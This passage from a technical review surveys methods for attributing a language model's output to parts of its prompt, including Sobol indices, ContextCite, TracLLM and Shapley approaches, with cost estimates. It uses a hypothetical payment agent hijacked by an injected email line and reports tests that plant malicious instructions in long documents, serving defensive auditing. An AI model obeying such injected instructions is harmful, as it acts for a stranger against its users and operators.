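Eight calls are enough if each of the three parts is only present or absent. The 5,000 calls are worthwhile when each part has many alternatives. For example, 50 system prompts, 50 user requests and 50 emails make 125,000 combinations. Each row of A then holds one choice for each part, and the hybrids change one choice at a time.

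If each of the 200 sentences is equally likely to be present or absent, redrawing one leaves it unchanged half the time, and the hybrid prompt is then identical to one the model has already run. Reusing those results reduces the total to about 102,000 calls. Masking each sentence only 5% of the time reduces it to about 21,000, but each sentence's index is then estimated from about 95 informative rows instead of 500.

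All these figures assume that the same prompt always gives the same score, as it does when the score is the log-probability of a fixed response. If the score comes from sampled replies, random variation between replies adds to the squared differences. As an extreme example, suppose an agent ignores its prompt and pays at random in 30% of runs. Two runs whose prompts differ in one part then differ in score as much, on average, as any other two runs, so the Jansen estimator gives every part a total index of 1. The first-order index would be about zero, because the noise cancels in its numerator.

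The full formula in *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of sensitivity to prompt changes, separates run-to-run variation from the effect of the prompt. The version used for the main results doesn't, and *Brittlebench* describes the resulting prompt share as an upper bound. Averaging ten replies per prompt cuts the noise variance to a tenth, but the two designs then require 50,000 and 2.02 million calls.

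### Independent parts and unnatural prompts

Splitting the variance among individual parts and their combinations requires the parts to vary independently. They rarely do in logs of real prompts, which is why the email got as much credit as the user's request even though it had no effect on payments. Random masks solve this problem because the auditor chooses at random whether to mask each part, independently of the others.

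But independent draws also produce prompts that nobody would write. If the user asks the model to shorten the second paragraph of a document, and each part of the prompt is included half the time, a quarter of the prompts will contain the request without the document. The model may then ask what to shorten, and the analysis will count that question as an effect of the document.

Francom and Nachtsheim point out that Sobol indices can also work when inputs depend on each other within groups, as long as the groups are independent of one another. An auditor could therefore treat the request and its document as one part, but wouldn't learn which of them mattered. Francom and Nachtsheim also describe the delta index, which allows dependent inputs. It compares the whole distribution of the output with its distribution when one input is fixed, and takes half the area between the two curves, averaged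 over the input's values. For a yes/no output, this is the average shift in the probability of "yes". In the original payment agent it is 3/8 for the ban and 1/8 for each request. Unlike a Sobol index, it stays the same if the auditor takes the logarithm of the output score. But it measures association, so it too would assign influence to the email that had no effect.

Deleting words inside a part creates a different kind of unnatural prompt. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how strange altered sentences from movie reviews looked to two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. They changed the 10 to 50% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, and counted a result as abnormal if the model found it more surprising than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges below cover three attribution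 methods:

| Change to the tokens | Abnormal to the instruction-tuned model | Abnormal to the model fine-tuned on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing them | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Inserting a placeholder for unknown words | 97–100% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Having a Pythia model rewrite them | 1.3–2.6% | 0.4–1.3% |

The instruction-tuned Gemma is much closer to a chatbot than the Gemma fine-tuned on reviews. Fel and colleagues' BERT was also fine-tuned on reviews, so their text result may make deletion look safer than it would be in an audit of an assistant. Deleting whole sentences should do less damage than deleting scattered tokens, because the remaining sentences are still grammatical, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh didn't test that.

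Fluent replacements largely avoid the problem, though with a larger editing model 6 to 11% of the rewritten sentences were still abnormal for the instruction-tuned Gemma. The replacements also weren't neutral, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained the editing models to reverse the prediction, to find out how few tokens that would take. An auditor who wants to measure what a system prompt contributes would do better to compare it with several plausible alternatives than with an empty slot.

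*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises two further objections to tests that cut or mask the input. The model may refuse because the text looks odd, or it may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Claude ignored the input in this way when it gave the same answer to a puzzle whose numbers were missing. Auditors can catch both problems by reading a sample of replies to the masked prompts before calculating anything.

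### Screening and emulators

An auditor who can't make 202,000 calls can first screen for the parts worth studying further. The Morris method starts from a random version of the prompt and changes one part at a time, in random order, until every part has changed once. Each step gives a measurement of the changed part's effect, given the changes already made. The auditor repeats this from several starting points and calculates the mean and spread of each part's effects.

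A path through *d* parts takes *d* + 1 calls, so four paths through 200 sentences take 804. Francom and Nachtsheim used four paths, or 44 runs, on a ten-input model of how metals deform. Inputs 6, 3 and 7 stood out in the plot of means and spreads, and the same three had the largest first-order indices in a Sobol analysis with two million runs.

In their example, a wide spread can mean either that an input interacts with others or that its effect is nonlinear, and the method can't distinguish the two. Parts that are only present or absent can't have a nonlinear effect on their own, so for them a wide spread means interaction (or sampling noise). The injected line in the payment agent has an effect of 1 in one context and 0 in the other three, which gives a mean of 0.25 and a spread of 0.43. Neither figure depends on how rare injections are in real use, because every path adds or removes the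 line once. But with four paths, there is a 32% chance that none tests the line in the one context where it works, so an auditor can't rule out a part after a short screening.

Another way to reduce the number of calls is to use an emulator, a fast statistical stand-in that Francom and Nachtsheim recommend for slow simulations. On the metal model, an emulator fitted to 1,000 runs matched the indices from two million direct runs. With 1,000 runs, one direct method was unreliable and another gave wide margins of error. The direct methods needed tens of thousands of runs to do about as well as the emulator. Francom and Nachtsheim suggest 10 to 1,000 runs per input, depending on the type of emulator. For a prompt with 200 sentences, each treated as an input, that would be 2,000 to 200,000 calls.

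Those savings may not carry over to language models. The metal model's output changes smoothly with its ten numerical inputs, while one added sentence can switch an agent from paying to refusing. An auditor should at least check the emulator's predictions on prompts it wasn't fitted to. A rewritten prompt probably needs a new emulator. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* and found that small changes to a prompt can severely alter the interactions among its parts even when the output stays the same.

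For smooth models, gradients offer another shortcut, because the average squared slope over many random points gives an upper bound on an input's total index. Francom and Nachtsheim calculated these bounds from 200 runs and correctly found that two of the ten inputs didn't matter. For the most important input, the bound was 1.6, which is uninformative because an index can't exceed 1. The bounds require inputs that vary continuously, so they don't hold for prompt parts. In the smoothed payment agent, the slope for the injected line is at most 0.15 at all eight real prompts, yet adding the line can raise the probability of payment by 0.96.

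### Swapping content inside the network

*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, June 2026) applies a Sobol-style formula to the inside of language models. Its Interchange-Sobol method measures how much the output depends on a component. A component is either a layer's attention block, which moves information between tokens, or its feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so it has 24 components.

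They ran the model on a prompt and replaced one component's output at the last token with the output of the same component on a different prompt. In a separate run, they set that output to zero. The score Y was the model's preference for the correct next token over a wrong one, and both interventions used Jansen's numerator:

sensitivity = the average of (Y before − Y after)<sup>2</sup> / (2 × Var(Y))

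For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", GPT-2 small ranks "Yahoo" first. Swapping in the first feed-forward block's output from a prompt about where the Cologne Carnival takes place lowered "Yahoo" to 95th. Over 500 pairs of prompts about facts, this block had the highest swap sensitivity of the 24 components, and swapping its output was 2.31 times as disruptive by this measure as setting it to zero. Three standard importance scores, including a gradient method, ranked the block between 9th and 13th.

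Guo and colleagues conclude that the wrong content can do more harm than no content, and that deletion is not a substitute for replacement. The ranking is weaker evidence for this than the direct comparison, because substituting the block's average output, a gentler kind of deletion, also ranked the block first. Its low rank under the standard scores may therefore come partly from how those scores are calculated. Replacing the block's output with random noise gave a sensitivity of 0.10, compared with 0.18 for a real swap, so a good part of the effect seems to come from disruption alone.

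They also controlled what the swap changed. When the two prompts had different subjects and relations (such as ownership or location), the first feed-forward block had a sensitivity of 0.214. This fell to 0.081 when the prompts shared a relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared a subject. For the attention block in a later layer, keeping the same subject had the larger effect. An auditor could apply this design to whole prompts by swapping one system prompt for another that differs only in tone, then for one that differs only in what it permits, to learn which property matters.

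The independence assumption is also violated here, because a layer's output depends on the layers before it. Guo and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error and note that choosing similar prompts for the swap doesn't remove the part due to dependence. They treat any sensitivity above 1 as a warning sign, because a true total index can't exceed 1. Sensitivities above 1 appeared in a task where the model has to continue a repeated pattern. In one example from that task, swapping the first feed-forward block moved the correct word from 1st place to 3,408th. A prompt auditor whose estimated total index is well above 1 should likewise suspect the sample or the replacements before trusting the estimate.

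The experiments covered two small models, GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and single-token answers. Each component mixes information from the system prompt, the user and any documents, so a component's high sensitivity doesn't show which of these sources its information came from.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared gradients with Sobol indices on system prompts, user requests and injected text. The closest evidence is Fel and colleagues' table for movie reviews, which covers single words in a classifier and includes no conflicting instructions.

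Such a study could use the open-source library described in *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which offers Sobol indices, one-at-a-time removal and six gradient methods for models that generate text. The library scores tokens, words or sentences, so an auditor would have to write code to mask a whole system prompt or tool result. Poché and colleagues say that attributions typically take 10 to 100 forward passes. With 100 passes, an auditor could use *N* = 20 for three parts but only *N* = 4 for 20 words, where Fel and colleagues' image scores were clearly worse.

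A first comparison of Sobol indices with gradients would take little compute. On an open-weight model, with the log-probability of a fixed response as the score, eight calls give the exact Sobol indices for three parts that can each be present or absent, and eight backward passes give the gradients for the same prompts. Repeating this for 1,000 different sets of system prompt, request and injected line would take 8,000 calls and 8,000 backward passes, and would show how often the two methods disagree about which part matters most.

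## Attributing answers to context with fewer model calls

The Sobol design takes 202,000 calls for a prompt of 200 sentences, and most of those calls measure sentences that barely affect the answer. Later methods need far fewer calls, mostly because they assume that only a few sentences matter. They come from research on context attribution, which looks for passages in a document or search result that led a model to write a particular statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the problem and distinguished it from citation, which names a passage that supports the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the misread sentence caused the statement even though no passage supports it.

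### Fitting a linear model to random deletions

ContextCite divides the context into sources, usually sentences. It deletes a random selection of them (about half on average), runs the model on what is left and records the probability of the original response. After repeating this with other random selections, it fits a linear model:

log-odds of the response ≈ *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*v*<sub>*n*</sub>

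Here *v*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if source *i* is present and 0 if it isn't, and the weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the source's attribution. Log-odds work better than probabilities because a linear model can produce values below 0 or above 1, which aren't valid probabilities. For the smoothed payment agent, an ordinary least-squares fit would recover the weights 8, 8 and −16 exactly.

Random deletion, like heavy Sobol masks, can reveal redundant sources. The fit would therefore give both payment requests a positive weight, whereas leave-one-out gave them zero. With enough deletions, each weight approaches the source's average effect over all possible selections of the other sources.

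In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, a question about the weather in Antarctica, the context has 98 sentences and the fit uses only 32 deletions. With more unknown weights than measurements, infinitely many linear models fit the data perfectly. ContextCite chooses among them with LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and so sets most weights to exactly zero. This works if few sources matter. In the example, two sentences accounted for nearly all of the response, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

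Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores in two ways. They deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sources and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. They also made new random deletions, added up the weights of the remaining sources, and checked whether these totals ranked the deletions in the same order as the actual probabilities. They tested two small models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradient norms, text similarity and leave-one-out. When they injected an instruction into the context, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time.

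*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* points out that both evaluations rely on likelihood. A large drop in the probability of one response doesn't show that the model would then answer differently, since it might give the same answer in other words.

The assumption that few sources matter can also fail. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations with agents, with a median of 77 sentences, and used 64 deletions for each attribution. The fit returned only a few non-zero weights, as LASSO tends to do when it has too little data, so a weight of zero doesn't prove that a sentence had no effect.

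Attribution is also difficult in conversations, because an agent's reply may depend on its own earlier message, which in turn depended on an email. *Tokengeist* works backward through the conversation by repeating the attribution on the sources it finds. With ContextCite as the scoring method and Qwen2.5-7B as the model, this raised the share of true sources found from 41.6% to 85.7%. Each further attribution requires another 64 calls.

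### Searching a long context

A search can avoid scoring every passage individually. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) first divides the context into a few large groups of passages and scores each group. It keeps the *K* groups that contributed most to the output, cuts each in half, scores the halves and again keeps the top *K*. The search ends when every remaining group is a single passage. With *K* = 5, no round scores more than ten groups, and each round runs the model on a shorter text than the one before.

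The group scores are modified Shapley values. To estimate ordinary ones, Wang and colleagues add the groups in several random orders and average each group's effect. They noticed that a group that works only in combination with another shows little effect in many orders, so they average only the largest 20% of its effects. They then take the maximum of this score and two simpler ones. The final scores help find influential passages but, unlike Shapley values, don't add up to the change in output.

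The main test hid the same malicious instruction at five random places in a long document. Each document was about 11,000 words long, in passages of 100 words, and each method had to name five passages. Precision is the share of those five that contained part of the instruction, and recall is the share of all such passages that the method found. For Llama 3.1 8B on the MuSiQue dataset, the results were:

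| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 0.04 | 9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Shapley sampling, 5 orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| ContextCite, 500 deletions | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| Shapley sampling, 20 orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |

Leave-one-out fails because four copies of the instruction remain whenever it deletes one. ContextCite does worse here than in its own injection test, probably because it has to find every copy instead of ranking one strong source first. No method can reach a recall of 1, because an instruction that straddles two passages counts as two and each method returns only five passages.

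The method in the last row gives the model one passage at a time, with no other context, and measures how likely the output becomes. It matches TracLLM here because any one copy of the instruction is enough to produce the output, and it takes about a hundredth of the time. It does poorly when two passages produce the output only in combination. In another test, Wang and colleagues hid one sentence giving Bob's favorite phrase and another telling the model to answer with that phrase. Scoring passages one at a time found 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%. An auditor could reasonably start with the single-passage test and run TracLLM's search only if no single passage explains the output.

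Wang and colleagues also tested TracLLM by deleting the passages it identified. When each document contained three copies of the instruction, the attack succeeded in 77% of cases before the deletion and 3% after.

The search gives no scores for the passages it discards, and it looks only for text that made the output more likely. If one group contains an injected instruction and a warning that blocks it, the group's score may be close to zero, and the search may drop both in the first round. Wang and colleagues prove that, with exact Shapley values and a large enough *K*, the search succeeds when the output requires all of certain passages or any one of them, but the payment agent's ban fits neither case.

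### Cheaper leave-one-out scores

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) keeps the leave-one-out score but computes it faster, partly by caching. A model's internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the auditor deletes the 50th of 100 sentences, the software can therefore reuse the results for the first 49. Caching halves the computation in theory, and it made scoring 1.6 times as fast in practice, with almost identical scores. It saves the least when the deleted text is near the beginning, so it helps very little when the auditor removes a system prompt.

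Deleting whole paragraphs before single sentences also reduces the number of model calls. For Llama 3.1 70B, the effect of deleting a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' separate scores. An auditor can therefore score the paragraphs first, keep the most influential ones, and delete single sentences only from those. For 200 sentences in 20 paragraphs, keeping the top two paragraphs takes 42 calls instead of 201, and half of those calls run on a much shorter text.

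The third way to reduce computation is to use a smaller stand-in model. Liu and colleagues used smaller Llama models to calculate the probability of the 70B model's response with and without each sentence of the context. On HotpotQA questions, the correlation with the 70B model's own sentence scores was 0.94 for the 8B model and 0.88 for the 1B model. Most sentences score close to zero on every model, so a few large values can produce a high correlation. A more direct test is whether the stand-in finds the sentences with unusually large effects on the 70B model. The 8B model's ten highest-scoring sentences included 85% of them, so a shortlist of ten would have missed about one in seven.

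Together, these savings made scoring more than 300 times as fast as before, and about 30 times as fast as generating the response. The scores were still closer to the 70B model's leave-one-out scores than rival methods' scores were. But ContextCite isn't designed to reproduce leave-one-out scores, so this comparison disadvantaged it, just as a test with five copies of one instruction disadvantaged leave-one-out.

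The evidence for stand-ins covers models from the same family answering questions about documents, not conflicts between an operator's instruction and an injected one. Laddha and colleagues found that the gpt-oss models followed operators' instructions over conflicting ones far more often than Qwen 3 did, so using a stand-in from another family could easily lead to the wrong source in such a conflict.

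Liaw and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee, which the other shortcuts for leave-one-out lack. They start from the gradient at the full prompt, which gives the linear part of every deletion's effect. They then estimate the rest from how the gradient changes in random directions, and test directly the few tokens whose estimates look least certain. For an error proportional to ε, the number of calls grows in proportion to

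√log(1/ε) / ε

and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. They also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better. The guarantee requires stability, which means that the higher-order terms in the expansion shrink quickly enough.

With ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 215, before an unknown constant factor. The method therefore saves nothing for 200 sentences but could save a lot for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. It needs the model's weights and a way to make tokens partly present. The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model on a small retrieval task.

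### Shapley values for tools and skill steps

An agent's behavior also depends on which tools it has. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats each tool as a part and estimates its Shapley value by running the agent with different sets of tools. It scores each response by how similar its meaning is to that of the response the agent gives with every tool available. It always tests removing each tool on its own, then tests a random sample of the other combinations. With eight tools and a sample of half the other combinations, this takes about 130 runs instead of 256.

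In a test with GPT-4o-mini, removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity by 0.67 on average, while removing the lowest-scoring one lowered it by 0.05. But the rule only halves the number of runs, which still grows exponentially with the number of tools. With 20 tools, it would require more than 500,000 runs. Removing a tool also removes its description and everything it would have returned, so a high score for an email tool doesn't show whether the agent relied on the user's real messages or on an instruction a stranger had planted in one.

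Agents may also receive a skill, which is a file of written steps for a task such as filling in a letter template. In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided three skills into 9, 10 and 11 steps and tested every possible selection of steps (512, 1,024 and 2,048 versions) on three instances of the task. Leave-one-out gave many steps the same score, partly because the success rate on three instances can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Shapley values separated the steps, and deleting steps from the highest Shapley value down lowered the success rate faster than deleting them in the order of the other rankings.

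Liu and colleagues then approximated the exact values with at most 3*n*<sup>2</sup> versions for *n* steps, or 300 for the ten-step skill. Their procedure stores every result and picks new versions that differ by one step from many versions it has already tested. Each such pair gives one measurement of a step's effect. In a trial with 99 versions, the procedure produced 206 measurements, compared with 130 from random orders. Its estimates were closer to the exact values than those of other sampling methods with the same number of versions. They are slightly biased because the procedure samples more often where effects vary most.

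Among the steps Liu and colleagues examined, the valuable ones tended to tell the agent what to do under a particular condition. In a scheduling skill, for example, one explained when to consider moving a job to another machine. By contrast, a remark about how Word stores text had a value of −0.02. They warn that if each step depends on the one before, removing any of them may stop the whole task, so a high value may reflect only the step's place in the sequence.

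### What an additive score leaves out

Shapley values and ContextCite's weights both give one number per part, which can't show that two parts work only together. For the strict payment agent, the best additive fit to all eight prompts explains 73% of the variance in payments, the same as the sum of the first-order indices. The remaining 27% comes from interactions, which an additive fit can't capture even with more calls.

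Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) measured this loss on Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*. They gave both models the problem "3+2=", preceded by one of seven short texts or none, and by any subset of ten solved sums, five of which had wrong answers. They ran all 8 × 2<sup>10</sup> = 8,192 possible prompts. For each prompt, they divided the probability of "5" by the probability of "5" after the question alone to get the output score.

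An additive regression explained 72% of the variance for Mistral and 76% for GPT-OSS. Adding interactions among up to four of the solved sums raised these figures to 85% and 80%. When Lauziere and colleagues selected only the strongest terms, most interactions between two wrong sums were positive (11 of 14 for Mistral and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS), meaning that the two wrong sums together did less harm than their separate effects added up.

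The additive weights had correlations of 0.969 and 0.997 with the parts' Shapley values, which Lauziere and colleagues take as validation. The agreement suggests the calculation is sound, but both measures average a part's effect over many prompts, so both hide the same interactions. "Pretend you're a math expert" lowered GPT-OSS's score by 3.06 on average, slightly more than "Ignore what I say next" did. This result comes from a single easy sum, but it shows that an auditor could badly misjudge an instruction's effect by guessing from its meaning.

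With more parts, finding the interactions becomes the main problem. A prompt with *n* parts has

2<sup>*n*</sup> − *n* − 1

possible interactions, one for every group of two or more. Five parts have 26. Two hundred sentences have 19,900 possible pairs, about 1.3 million groups of three, and roughly 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup> groups in total.

*SPEX* (2025) avoids testing every combination of parts by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that these involve few parts. For 100 parts and interactions of up to five, it still needs about 20,000 calls. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It uses the finding that when a group of parts has an important interaction, so do most of the smaller groups formed by removing one part. Decision trees find such nested patterns easily, so *ProxySPEX* fits trees to the model's outputs under random deletions and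 extracts the interactions from the trees. These fits were about 15 to 25% more faithful than LASSO at predicting the effect of new deletions. With more calls, the fit with interactions kept improving after LASSO had stopped.

An interaction found with one prompt may not survive a small edit, though. Qin and colleagues calculate the interaction of two words as the output with both present, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. For the two payment requests, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which cancels the double counting of two requests that are each sufficient. For a larger group *S*, the formula is

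interaction of *S* = the sum, over all subsets *T* of *S*, of (−1)<sup>|*S*| − |*T*|</sup> × (output with only *T* present)

where |*S*| is the number of words in *S*. They applied it to multiple-choice questions on 50 open models, with five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. In their case studies, 60 to 80% of the large interactions were unstable between two templates even when the model gave the same answer. Unstable here means that the interaction changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

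In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" barely changed the interaction of "lay" and "eggs", from 0.62 to 0.61. But the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched to a wrong answer. In general, interactions among many words were the least stable. Interactions were more stable in larger models and instruction-tuned models, but mainly when they involved few words.

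Part of this instability may come from the formula. The interaction of *k* words combines 2<sup>*k*</sup> outputs, so small independent changes in those outputs accumulate. The typical error is 4 times that of a single output for four words, and 32 times for ten. An auditor who reports that a system prompt and an email act together should still repeat the test with a few harmless formatting changes.

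### Calls for 5 parts and for 200 sentences

In the table below, every part is either present or absent, and the output score is the log-probability of a fixed response, so each version of the prompt needs only one call. Calls on short and long prompts count equally. Shapley sampling uses 20 random orders. Each order adds *n* − 1 calls, since all orders share the calls on the empty and full prompts.

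| Method | 5 parts | 200 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 201 |
| Full enumeration | 32 | 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup> |
| Random ablation with additive regression | at most 32 | 64 to 500 |
| Random ablation with interactions | at most 32 | 3,100 to 12,200 |
| Shapley sampling | at most 32 | 3,982 |
| Search with Shapley sampling, *K* = 5 | no search needed | about 1,050 |

For the additive regression, ContextCite usually uses 64 deletions, and the TracLLM comparison uses 500. The range for interactions comes from Butler and colleagues' experiments, which used 2 to 8 times *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* deletions. The figure for the search covers six rounds, with eight groups in the first and up to ten in each of the others. It excludes TracLLM's two simpler scores.

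A prompt with five parts has only 32 versions, so the auditor can run them all and calculate every score exactly. For a prompt with 200 sentences, leave-one-out takes fewer calls than Shapley sampling but can miss repeated instructions. Additive regression can take even fewer calls if only a few sentences matter. If the auditor scores each version from ten sampled replies instead of probabilities, the 32 versions take 320 calls and leave-one-out on 200 sentences takes 2,010.

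## Separating a part's effect from wording and sampling noise

Ten sampled replies for each version of a prompt may be far too few. If an agent makes a payment in 3 of 10 runs with an injected line and in 2 of 10 without it, the line may have had no effect, because two sets of ten runs on the same prompt could easily differ by that much. Even a difference too large to attribute to chance shows only that the edit mattered, not necessarily that the line's content did. Deleting a line also shortens the prompt and moves the text after it, and models often answer differently after edits that keep the meaning.

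Auditors can reduce differences between runs by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, or by fixing the random numbers used for those choices. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls both remedies brittle because they work only on exactly the same model. Lowering the temperature can also hide the behavior an auditor is looking for. An agent that makes an unwanted payment in 10% of runs at its normal setting might never make it at temperature zero.

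### A harmless edit for comparison

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested whether a model's diagnoses depend on the patient's gender. They took 919 medical exam questions in which gender shouldn't affect the diagnosis and swapped every gendered word. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Then they left the gender alone and had another model reword one sentence of each question. The answer changed for 14.1% of questions, so most of the apparent gender effect could be a reaction to any edit at all.

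They explain that no edit to a text changes only one thing. Replacing "he" with "she" changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the tokens, and the model may react to the new tokens for reasons unrelated to gender. The reworded sentence works like a placebo in a drug trial because it changes the text but keeps the patient's gender the same.

The comparison edit has to be about as large as the edit under test. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B's answer to a question about home care changed in 6% of cases. When they reworded 60%, the answer changed in 14%. They therefore gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write each paraphrase so that it changed the same share of tokens as the targeted edit. In one description, the gender swap changed one of 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

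Counting changed answers misses smaller shifts, so they also measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the answer probabilities before and after an edit. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL(P, M) = the sum, over all answers *k*, of P(*k*) × log<sub>2</sub>[P(*k*)/M(*k*)]

The JSD is 0 if two answer distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the most likely answer is still "yes", but the JSD is 0.021. For each case, Yang and colleagues subtracted the paraphrase's JSD from the targeted edit's and tested whether the average difference was above zero.

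### Which effects survived

| Edit | Effect without a comparison | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in medical questions, 8B model | 14.9% of answers change | Paraphrases change 14.1%, no clear difference |
| Gender in medical questions, 70B model | 7.4% of answers change | Paraphrases change 6.0%, a small but significant excess |
| Gender and writing style in triage decisions, two models | An earlier study had reported effects of both | 5 of 120 tests significant |
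| Gender, race and age in 70 decision scenarios, two models | Up to 1.00 in log-odds | 0 of 14 contrasts significant on either model |
| Gender in biographies of professors and nurses, 32B model | 0.49 in log-odds | Effect remains |

All five significant triage results came from one edit on the smaller model, which added exclamations and words such as "really". These results are still a little uncertain because such edits changed about half the tokens or more, while the paraphrases sometimes changed fewer.

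In the triage study, Yang and colleagues also checked for run-to-run noise. They drew ten replies to every prompt and compared each edit's effect with the variation among replies to the same prompt. The effect exceeded that variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 failed the comparison with paraphrases. The paraphrase test is more demanding and uses a different statistic, so differences in wording may not explain all 12 failures.

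An effect that isn't significant may still be real. The triage study had only 100 patient descriptions, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase can slightly change the meaning of a medical text, which makes their test stricter than intended. They checked that the test can detect a strong effect. When they asked the 8B model whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of its answers, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did.

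The "0 of 14" result for the 70 decision scenarios is less reassuring than it looks, because the JSD ignores direction. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average on Llama 3.1 70B. Paraphrases could move single decisions just as far, but if they raised some and lowered others, their average effect would be close to zero. Yang and colleagues didn't test for direction here.

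In the biographies, changing a person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.49 on Qwen3-32B. This changed hardly any answers, because the shift was small compared with the variation in log-odds between biographies (a standard deviation of 15 to 20). An auditor who suspects that a system prompt slants answers one way should test for a shift in that direction, not just for change.

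The same idea applies to prompt parts. An auditor who replaces a system prompt can also paraphrase the old one for comparison. If the auditor deletes a line instead, the random deletions used to check gradient scores serve the same purpose if they are about as long as that line.

### Question, wording and run

Comparison edits test one part at a time, while *Brittlebench* measures how much rewording matters across a whole benchmark. Let Y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Y depends on the question D, the prompt version P and the run R.

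The derivation applies the law of total variance twice. This law says that a quantity's variance equals the variance of its group averages plus the average variance within groups. Grouping the results by question and version gives

Var(Y) = Var<sub>D,P</sub>(E<sub>R</sub>[Y]) + E<sub>D,P</sub>[Var<sub>R</sub>(Y)]

where E is an average over the variables in its subscript. The second term is run-to-run variation. The first still mixes questions and versions, but grouping it by question separates them:

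Var(Y) = Var<sub>D</sub>(E<sub>P,R</sub>[Y]) + E<sub>D</sub>[Var<sub>P</sub>(E<sub>R</sub>[Y])] + E<sub>D,P</sub>[Var<sub>R</sub>(Y)]

The three terms are item difficulty, prompt perturbation and run-to-run variation. For example, suppose a benchmark has two questions. The model always answers the first correctly. It answers the second correctly in 80% of runs with half the wordings and in 20% with the other half.

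| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty | Variance of 1 and 0.5 | 0.0625 | 33% |
| Prompt perturbation | Average of 0 and 0.09 | 0.045 | 24% |
| Run-to-run variation | Average of 0 and 0.16 | 0.08 | 43% |
| Total | 0.75 × 0.25 | 0.1875 | 100% |

*Brittlebench* ran each version of each question only once. With one run per wording, about half of the results for the second question are correct and half are wrong, and we can't tell which of these differences would have appeared with a single wording. The terms for wording and sampling noise therefore merge, and the prompt share rises from 24% to 67%. This is why the published prompt shares are upper bounds. They should be close to the true shares for models that answer almost the same way every time.

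On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the prompt share was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the 2025 commercial models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A single type of edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

These shares are upper bounds only for the edits in the study, which were sometimes drastic. One gave every word a 50% chance of a typing error. Another put five quotation marks at each end of the question, which lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43% to 22%. Paraphrases lowered most models' scores by about a point or less, although GPT-5 lost up to 5.7 points. *Brittlebench* acknowledges that a harsher set of edits would raise every model's prompt share, so the one-half figure doesn't describe how these models react to ordinary rewording.

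### Originality and the number of ideas

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, could separate run-to-run variation from the effect of the prompt because they drew 100 replies for every combination of 12 models and 10 prompts. Every prompt asked for uses for a plastic bottle. A scoring program rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged these ratings over each reply. They also counted the ideas. For each output score, they fitted the model

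Y = overall mean + effect of the model + effect of the prompt + effect of their combination + run-to-run error

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Run-to-run variation | 10.6% | 33.7% |

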